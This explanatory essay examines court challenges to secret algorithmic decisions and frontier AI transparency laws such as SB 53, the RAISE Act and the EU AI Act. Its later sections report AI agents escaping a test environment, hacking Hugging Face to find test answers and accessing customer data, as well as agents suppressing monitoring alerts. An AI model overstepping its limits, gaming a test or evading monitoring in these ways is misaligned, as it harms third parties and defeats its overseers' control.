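Teachers in Houston, Texas, could lose their jobs because of secret scores. From 2011 to 2015 the school district rated them using EVAAS, software from the company SAS that compared the growth in their students' test results with the state average. The final index was this difference divided by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. If a teacher's students gained 4.02 points less than average and the standard error was 2, her index would be −2.01 and she would get the lowest of five ratings. A shortfall of 3.98 points would give her −1.99 and the next rating up. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between two such scores. But the district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and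 between 20% and 25% of them left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

SAS treated the EVAAS code as a trade secret and did not show it even to the district, which never checked the scores. Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014, according to Education Week (2017). The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let their due process claim go ahead in its main ruling, *Houston Federation of Teachers vs. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The judge relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. The judge found a general description of EVAAS inadequate for the teachers, just as knowing the laboratory's general methods had been inadequate for the controllers.

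A Houston teacher could not have checked her score even with the formula and all her own students' results, because the score also depended on the results of other teachers' students. The district had told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake in a single score. A correction would require the district to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which might change everyone else's scores.

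The judge rejected the teachers' other claims, which were that the scores were irrational, too vague and a breach of equal protection. One of the teachers' experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results, and the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The teachers could therefore object that nobody could tell whether SAS had applied its method correctly, but they could not get the method struck down for being poor.

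The ruling only allowed the due process claim to go to trial, and the two sides settled in October 2017. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The teachers had not asked for damages. The union identified twelve members whom the district had begun to dismiss over low scores, and all twelve resigned, retired or accepted another post. There seems to be no report that any of them got their old job back.

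Claimants who use this argument don't have to find an error, which helps a great deal when the evidence is secret. But they need a right that the secrecy infringes, such as a property interest in a job or the right to private life, and their opponent usually has to be a public body. They also have to show that the secret system matters to the outcome. Banning a secret score would do little for the refused loan applicant in the earlier example, because her lender could still turn her down on other grounds.

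### The defendant who lost

Eric Loomis made a similar argument in Wisconsin and lost, although his liberty was at stake. The judge who sentenced him had a report from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment program, that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The developer would not disclose the algorithm, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy without seeing how it was calculated.

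In July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously ruled against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court pointed out that he could check the questions and answers listed in his report, and that the scores rested largely on criminal history, according to the developer's published guide. The sentencing judge had also given reasons for the sentence that were independent of the score. Equivant, the developer, stresses in its own account, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, that the score was therefore not decisive. The court let Wisconsin courts keep using COMPAS within certain limits, but required the reports given to judges to include a warning that the method was secret.

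Loomis, like a loan applicant who sees her data but not the formula, could have spotted a conviction that wasn't his. But he couldn't check how much it had added to his score or whether the software had a fault, and the Houston judge thought due process required that kind of check.

The Houston judge mentioned Loomis's case in a footnote and described COMPAS as a factor that had not determined the sentence. The school district had also claimed that its scores were only one factor, but its target for removing low-rated teachers made that impossible to believe. German courts similarly asked borrowers how heavily a bank had relied on a SCHUFA score. This is hard to know for a sentencing judge, who may not know how much the words "high risk" influenced the sentence. An organisation that wants to keep its algorithm secret also has a reason to call it advisory. On the other hand, if Loomis had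 won a new hearing without COMPAS, the judge could have imposed the same sentence for the other reasons already given.

### Systems that come back

A government that loses because of secrecy can try again with a better law or better documents. The SyRI judgment faulted the safeguards in the system's legislation but did not forbid the state to link databases to look for fraud. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law, nicknamed "Super SyRI" by opponents, on data-sharing partnerships between public bodies and private parties. The law covers different partnerships, so it does not directly replace SyRI, and it is unclear what, if anything, took over SyRI's neighbourhood projects.

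Houston's teachers went back to court in 2023, after a superintendent installed by the state introduced a new evaluation system that affected their jobs and pay. Their earlier case had only been about scores that nobody could verify, so they needed a different legal argument. In its petition, the Houston Federation of Teachers (2023) argued that the district had ignored a state law giving teachers a say in how it designs such systems. A judge temporarily blocked the new system the day after the union sued, according to Texas AFT, the union's state organisation. As in Arkansas, the authorities can fix this defect by consulting properly.

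### Making the company prove its case

Deliveroo's riders in Italy knew roughly how the company ranked them, but not how it calculated the ranking. On Mondays they booked their shifts for the following week, and their statistics placed them in one of three groups, each of which could start booking at a different time. One rider, Antonio Prisco, had been in all three groups and told the court how many hours he could usually book from each.

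| Calendar opens | Riders admitted | Hours Prisco could book |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | Best 15% | Up to 40 |
| 15:00 | Next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 17:00 | Everyone else | 1 or 2 |

The statistics had two parts. "Reliability" fell when riders did not log in within 15 minutes of the start of a shift they had booked, and "participation" depended on working on weekend evenings. Three unions from the CGIL federation sued in December 2019, arguing that the system punished riders for going on strike. A union lawyer, Fassina (2021), in *L’algoritmo Franck, cieco ma non troppo*, credits riders with working out how the platform functioned by observing it and comparing notes with their union delegates. (The title refers to Deliveroo's algorithm Frank, though Deliveroo told the court that Frank only assigned orders and had nothing to do with the ranking.)

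Under Italian discrimination law, once claimants present facts, which may include statistics, that make discrimination seem likely, the company must prove that there was none. The unions didn't have to name a rider who had lost shifts after a strike. They showed that the app let riders log in only from inside the delivery zone, so a striker who wanted to protect her score would have had to turn up at work. Cancelling in advance would have let Deliveroo find a replacement. A union official also testified that riders were reluctant to strike because they feared losing future work.

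Deliveroo denied that cancelling less than 24 hours before a shift also hurt a rider's statistics. The Tribunale di Bologna (2021) answered that Deliveroo had never explained how it calculated the statistics, and that the company had to prove its claim because it was closest to the evidence. This is close to an adverse inference, in which a court draws a conclusion against a party that withholds evidence it controls. The judge also had evidence from Deliveroo's website, which warned riders that a late cancellation could lower their statistics, and from the company's only witness, who eventually conceded that this was possible. Deliveroo's silence made it easier for the judge to accept this evidence, but she might have been more hesitant to find against the company on its silence alone.

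Deliveroo also argued that the system was neutral because it did not take into account why a rider had missed a shift. The judge considered this the problem, because the rule treated strikers and sick riders like people who simply hadn't bother to come. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the company can justify it. Deliveroo already made exceptions for riders injured on the job and for crashes of its own software, so it could have made others. Its main justification was that riders were self-employed, which the judge found insufficient.

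She ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000, publish the ruling on its website and pay for an extract in a national newspaper. Two months earlier, on 2 November 2020, Deliveroo had stopped using the statistics to control access to the calendar. The order gave individual riders no compensation. In *L'ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell'algoritmo*, Fava (2021) argues that it left the company's business model and the riders' situation unchanged. This seems a little harsh, since the lawsuit may have been why Deliveroo dropped the ranking, although the company never admitted that and defended the old system to the end.

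To use this approach, a claimant needs some facts to start with, and either a law that shifts the burden of proof or a judge willing to hold the company's silence against it. The Amsterdam appeal court held it against Uber that the company could not show what its human reviewers had contributed. The riders in Bologna had an easier start than most, because Deliveroo had published the two criteria and the damaging rule about missed shifts. Someone who knows only that a bank refused her has no such facts, though a group can sometimes produce them by pooling its records, as Uber's drivers did with their pay.

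### Proof from results in Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system called Robodebt to claim back social security payments. People's entitlements each fortnight depended on their earnings in that fortnight. Robodebt took a person's earnings from tax records, often for a whole year, and spread them evenly over the period. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, while still on her employer's books. Robodebt would count her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight. If she had claimed benefits only while she had no income, and had truthfully reported this, it would count A$13,000 as unreported earnings.

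The system then asked her to explain the difference, and if she could not produce payslips or bank statements, sometimes from years earlier, it raised a debt. The agency, Centrelink, had thus shifted the burden of proof onto her. Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020), the lawyers for the first two people to challenge Robodebt in the Federal Court, report in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* that only 1.1% of debts received a formal internal review, and that reviewers often used the same averaging again.

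Centrelink claimed that their first client, Madeleine Masterton, owed A$3,725.04. Within a week of her filing suit in February 2019, Centrelink cut the debt to A$602.87. After a second recalculation it accepted that she owed nothing, and the government argued that the court had nothing left to decide. The lawyers filed a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund of more than A$1,700 Centrelink had taken towards a debt of A$3,215.38. Centrelink then obtained her payslips and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48. Later calculations, released under freedom of information law, showed that it had underpaid her by about A$480.

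On 27 November 2019 the government agreed to court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid. It conceded that it had no evidence she had earned the same amount every fortnight, and her own reports suggested she had not. This ground was more useful to other people than the payslips were, because if averaging alone can't prove a debt, everyone with such a debt can have it cancelled without showing what they earned. Nobody needed the software's code either, since error-free code would have carried out the same unlawful calculation.

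Individual victories had not had this effect. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 decisions by May 2017, but the government neither appealed nor changed the system. The sums involved were much larger after Amato's case and the start of a class action.

| | Amount (A$) | People |
|---|---|---|
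| Debts unlawfully claimed | 1,763 million | About 433,000 |
| Money recovered, which the government promised to refund | 751 million | About 381,000 |
| First settlement, including legal costs | 112 million | About 394,000 |
| Compensation in the second settlement | Up to 475 million | About 125,000 registered |

The government had refunded A$707.9 million by the time of the first settlement in 2021. That settlement mostly paid people interest on money they should never have lost, averaging about A$260 each after legal costs. The average under the second settlement should be at most about A$3,500 after a litigation funder takes A$35 million, based on the number of registered claimants in Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Services Australia said in October 2026, in *New robodebt class action settlement*, that fixed payments of A$1,000 or A$1,750 would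 go out by March 2027. People who want their losses assessed individually must wait until mid-2028.

Showing that an algorithm's results are wrong works well when the law defines the correct answer and somebody has the records to prove it. It would not have helped a welfare claimant in Rotterdam contest her risk score, because the law defined no correct score.

### Did the threat of disclosure produce the settlements?

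Disclosure did play a large part in the second Robodebt settlement, though the disclosed material concerned officials rather than software. In 2021 the judge saw little evidence that ministers or public servants had known the scheme was unlawful. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to demand evidence, then published thousands of documents, many of which had never been produced in the class action. These allowed the claimants to allege misfeasance in public office, which requires showing that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) set aside the first settlement and approved the second, much larger one. People got their refunds without these documents, but they probably would not have got the additional A$475 million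 without them.

Since the documents were already public, the government can't have agreed to the second settlement to keep them secret. Secrecy is a more plausible motive for the first settlement. The claimants had already alleged that the government knew it was acting unlawfully, and a trial might have exposed what officials had written to each other. The judge also thought parts of the claim were weak and called the A$112 million settlement "very favourable" to the claimants. But the government had already conceded the main legal point, and it may have wanted to end an embarrassing case.

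A trial in Houston was unlikely to expose SAS's trade secrets, because the judge had written that the right remedy was to overturn the district's policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The teachers' expert had received far more access to the code than a teacher could get, but still could not reproduce the scores, and this failure became part of the teachers' evidence. The teachers therefore won with some disclosure. The district had little to lose by settling, because it had ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

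The prospect of losing in court seems to have mattered more than the prospect of disclosure. Deliveroo stopped using its ranking less than four weeks before the final hearing, and Centrelink told its staff to stop relying on averaging alone two weeks before Amato's hearing. Deliveroo then asked the judge to end the case because the system no longer existed. She refused because the unions also wanted a declaration and damages, but she did not order Deliveroo to reveal how it had calculated the statistics.

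## What must frontier AI developers disclose, and who can act on it?

Drivers, claimants and borrowers contest decisions about themselves, but newer laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) address dangers to many people at once. Examples include a model that helps somebody build a biological weapon or one that breaks into computers on its own. These laws require developers to disclose how they manage such dangers. They don't give anyone an individual explanation, and they leave it mostly to public authorities to act on what developers disclose.

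### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

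A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Whenever a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played in them. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

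Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Journalists and researchers can't get the incident reports through a public records request. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year.

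Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But no regulator or judge has to approve a redaction, whereas a European credit scorer that claims trade secrecy must show the supposed secret to a regulator or judge.

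Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that published nothing would face no fine under this law. The public has no private right of action, meaning that individuals can't sue over a breach themselves. Employees can sue if their company punishes them for reporting dangers, but late amendments narrowed this protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). It now covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a breach has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

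### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. The amended law will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of its text with language from California's law. The original act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). New York now uses California's definition of a frontier model and its revenue threshold of $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that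 lawmakers also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York's law still differs from California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's financial regulator will also be able to write detailed rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state could therefore demand more informative documents without passing another law. California gave no agency such broad power. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

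### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. Each developer must publish a summary of the content it used for training and adopt a copyright policy. It must also prepare technical documentation, including the amount of computation used in training, for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Businesses that build products on a model are entitled to a separate set of documents.

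The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, limit its risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

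A developer that signed the safety chapter sends the EU's AI Office its full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. The developer publishes summaries only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office therefore sees much more than the public, while California relies more on publication.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

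| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in training | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵ for systemic risk |
| Revenue needed for the main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Main published documents | Safety framework, report on each new frontier model | Largely the same | Summary of training content; under the code, some safety summaries |
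| Given only to an authority | Internal-use risk summaries, incident reports | Largely the same | Technical documentation, full safety documents, incident reports |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and financial regulator | European Commission |
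| Private right of action | Only for whistleblowers | None | None in the Act |

A business that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office about the developer. Approved consumer organisations may also be able to bring collective actions under a separate EU directive. There seems to be no record of such an action against a frontier developer, or of a fine under the general-purpose model rules.

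### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration prefers a single, light national standard. Congress failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission had already suggested that it might use its own powers to override state AI laws. Twenty-four attorneys general opposed the idea in a letter, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

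An executive order can't repeal a state law. Either Congress has to pass a statute that overrides the law, or a court has to find that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Neither seems to have happened to SB 53 by early December 2026. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Trump has also laid out a safety framework for the industry to apply to itself, and that companies had begun adopting it by October. Because the framework is voluntary, it does not release them from their duties to the states.

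### Models below the computation threshold

The American laws may not cover some of the models they were written for. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) states that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts operations as the statute does, those models are not frontier models under California's SB 53, which therefore did not require a transparency report on any of them. Developers may report incidents involving these models but don't have to.

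Anthropic probably can't avoid the law this way. "Most" suggests that at least one of its models was over the threshold, and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one such model. It then needs a safety framework, but the framework only has to cover its frontier models. Anthropic publishes long reports on its other models anyway, so this gap matters more for a developer that discloses only what the law requires.

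The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A hypothetical model that needed 6 × 10²⁵ operations for its original training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would total 9 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. If the developer then spent another 2 × 10²⁵ on an update, the total would rise to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the updated model would be covered, even if it were hardly more dangerous than before. The first version would already be at nine times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The EU also counts computation used to generate artificial training data, which the California text doesn't mention. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities.

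A company can apply a threshold based on computation before anyone knows what the model can do. But the threshold becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to build more capable models with the same computation, and Anthropic attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it.

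Outsiders also can't tell which models are covered, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish the number of operations used to train a model. According to Anthropic, public estimates for its models have typically been too high. A watchdog that complains about a missing report may be told that the law never applied to the model. German borrowers had a similar problem when they had to prove that a bank had relied on a score.

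### A complaint based on a published framework

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has made the clearest use of SB 53's disclosures so far. In September 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026).

In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that the law requires. In it, OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project noticed this without inside information, by comparing the framework with the reports on the models.

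OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had evaluated the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra's hacking abilities "critical", the highest level. OpenAI said the older policy was the foundation of its approach and the new framework explained how its practices fit particular regulations. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control.

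OpenAI's reply seems weak on that point, since the law requires a company to follow its published framework, whatever other policies it has. But missing tiers don't prove that OpenAI never assigned any. It may have assessed loss of control privately, in which case it would have broken a duty to publish the results but not its commitment to assess the risk. Somebody would need OpenAI's internal records to find out.

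The Midas Project can't demand those records or sue under SB 53, so it has to persuade the attorney general to act. If he proved three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, or 0.6% of the minimum annual revenue for a large frontier developer. There seems to be no public record that he has brought such a claim, that any developer has paid a fine under SB 53, or that OpenAI has added the missing tiers.

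This kind of complaint also works only against a company that has made specific promises. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own risk thresholds, and a vague framework is much harder to violate than one with four categories and three tiers. Other developers that saw OpenAI's experience might reasonably promise less.

### An incident that developers did not have to report

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little human direction, had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets.

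California's authorities thought the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Their view is understandable given the statute's definitions. A developer has to report a loss of control over a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. A developer also has to report a model that deceives its monitors, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

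The definition has a sensible purpose, because a state office that received a report on every strange laboratory result might overlook the important ones. But an attack on another company by hundreds of escaped agents seems like exactly the kind of early warning lawmakers wanted. OpenAI apparently agrees. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company, which had opposed the law, now wanted a tougher version. No amendment seems to have passed since. In November 2026, Ziosi's *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still listed serious-incident reporting among the things California needs to improve.

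### What the lawsuits and investigations rely on

California sued OpenAI over the hack under laws older and broader than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena (a legally binding demand for information) at the end of that month, and sued on 16 November. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance. News reports of the complaint do not mention a claim under SB 53.

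According to Xinhua's summary, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of those incidents public. Outsiders could not have found the others by reading OpenAI's published documents. Those incidents may have been minor, and the law may not have required OpenAI to report them, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI hid anything serious.

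Bonta also used what OpenAI had chosen to publish. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he cited the company's disclosure that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI objected that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

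The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, which a penalty under SB 53 would not achieve. It also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Two hundred violations by each would bring $1 million in penalties, the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total will depend on what the judge counts as a violation, and could be very large if every misled customer counted separately.

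Other states also responded to the hack by demanding information. Fifteen of them jointly called for transparency from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Alabama, one of the fifteen, then issued its own subpoena, which its Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

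Another group of state lawsuits concerns harm to ChatGPT users. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) begins by disputing what OpenAI tells parents about its parental controls. Florida also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Boone reports that by mid-November at least eight states had sued OpenAI over the chatbot, alleging that it harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia and violence. These claims rest on what happened to users and what OpenAI told them. SB 53's frameworks would be of little help because they cover catastrophes, not what a chatbot tells a teenager in distress.

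Officials have also asked for OpenAI's internal documents in that dispute. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of a group of states, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). The subpoena covered minors and elderly people, the use of health data, and company policies. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) describes the state's order that xAI stop creating and distributing sexual images of people without their consent. California could start from the images themselves, which a company can hardly keep secret once they have spread online.

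The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC does not enforce SB 53 and is using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. A published framework could still matter to the FTC, because a company that breaks the promises in its framework may be deceiving its customers. The FTC has not announced any finding against either company.

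On 12 November 2026 the consumer rights group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

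The warnings, which are mostly voluntary, help the nonprofits show that the companies know of the danger. They are weaker evidence that any particular practice is unfair, because someone can believe both that a technology is dangerous and that responsible companies should build it. If such statements start to hurt the companies in court, their leaders will have a reason to stop making them. If they stopped, the public would lose a source of information that no law guarantees. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require executives to disclose their concerns about it.

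A private plaintiff might also be able to sue over a breach of SB 53 through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over an unlawful business practice if it has cost them money or property. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's Supreme Court allowed customers to base such a claim on a banking statute that gave them no right to sue. Nobody seems to have tested this with SB 53. The Midas Project, for example, would struggle to show that a missing risk tier had cost it money or property.

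### The right to an explanation under Article 86

The EU's AI Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation of some decisions, separate from its rules on general-purpose models. Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, manage workers or determine who gets public benefits. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

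Unlike the GDPR's right to learn the logic of an automated decision, this right applies even when a human takes part in the decision. The Uber driver who lost his case in Amsterdam because the company had interviewed him could have used it if software had contributed to his deactivation. A borrower who was refused a loan could ask the bank itself for an explanation, without first proving that the bank had relied on a score produced by another company.

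However, Article 86 doesn't entitle her to her data, the formula or a new decision. Article 86 adds nothing where other EU law already gives a person this explanation. It also seems to exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, because the Act's definition of AI doesn't cover such software. That would probably exclude BOSCO, which checks Spanish households against fixed legal conditions, and the invented lender's points formula.

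It is not entirely clear when the right begins. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a week earlier postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 86 is outside the chapter containing those duties, so a claimant could argue that it already applies. The organisation would answer that the rules defining a high-risk system are in the postponed chapter, so no system legally counts as high-risk yet. The second reading seems more likely to prevail, so people should probably not count on the right before December 2027. Even then, the Act largely exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, though those used by public authorities have a later deadline.

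If a bank used a frontier model to assess loan applications, a refused applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation. Article 86 would not require the developer to give her one, though the developer would have to give the bank some documentation on the model's capabilities and limits.

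## Do the lessons carry over to frontier AI?

How far the experience with credit scores and care budgets applies to frontier AI depends largely on whether there is a decision to contest. The same frontier model may worry both a borrower whose bank used it to refuse her a loan and a hospital that fears hackers will use it. The borrower can point to a decision about her, which the bank can reverse, but no one has made a decision about the hospital.

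### Similarities and differences

Frontier developers give reasons for secrecy similar to those in earlier cases. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 kinds of information about the main models of 13 companies. Anthropic's entry lists 27 of these kinds as proprietary. Google declined to give figures on computation, saying they could help competitors and, combined with other details, attackers. Uber said much the same about its fraud controls. But Uber was disobeying a court by 2023, whereas Anthropic and Google were free to refuse a request that came from academics.

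Outsiders also have trouble checking what developers do publish. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses laws that require developers to describe their training data. A model can learn from a book without reproducing it, so testing the finished model may not reveal that the description left the book out. Some false descriptions may be discovered only if a data worker or supplier complains.

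Opponents can still use a company's own statements against it, as they did with Deliveroo's website and OpenAI's safety framework, but somebody has to read those statements first. *Transparent to whom* argues that algorithms can't be held accountable without a critical audience. In Idaho, the plaintiffs' lawyers were that audience, and the judge in their case could freeze the budgets.

However, a frontier model contains no short rule to disclose. No single number in its weights corresponds to the invented lender's 120-point deduction for a missed payment. Many of the feared harms haven't happened yet, or would fall on people who never used the model. Releasing a model also doesn't take a benefit away from anyone, so nobody has a claim like that of Idaho's Medicaid recipients. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), a law paper, lists the ability to challenge the basis of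 erroneous decisions as one benefit of disclosure, but that benefit requires a decision about a person.

Not all of these objections apply to the borrower. Nobody can read the model she is dealing with, but she has a decision to contest, and the law may entitle her to reasons and accurate data.

### Two contests, step by step

Suppose the invented lender replaces its points formula with a frontier model. It gives the model each applicant's file and a page of written instructions, and the model approves or refuses the loan. The applicant's file still shows a missed payment that never happened, and the model refuses her.

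In the other example, a developer has promised to test every new model's hacking ability and to add safeguards if one exceeds a stated level. The developer reported that its latest model stayed below that level. A hospital's head of security doubts this, because the model found a serious flaw in the hospital's network in one afternoon.

| Step | Refused borrower | Worried hospital |
|---|---|---|
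| Learn of the problem | The lender refuses her, perhaps without mentioning the model | The developer announces the model |
| Obtain information | Her file, the instructions, the model's version and its output | The framework and a summary of the tests |
| Understand it | She knows her own payment history | The hospital needs a security expert |
| Find a defect | The false missed payment | Weak tests, which the summary may not reveal |
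| Find a legal ground | Credit or data protection law | The developer broke its own framework |
| Reach a forum | The lender, a regulator or a court | A complaint to a public authority |
| Obtain a remedy | A new decision on the loan | A fine or better safeguards, if the authority acts |

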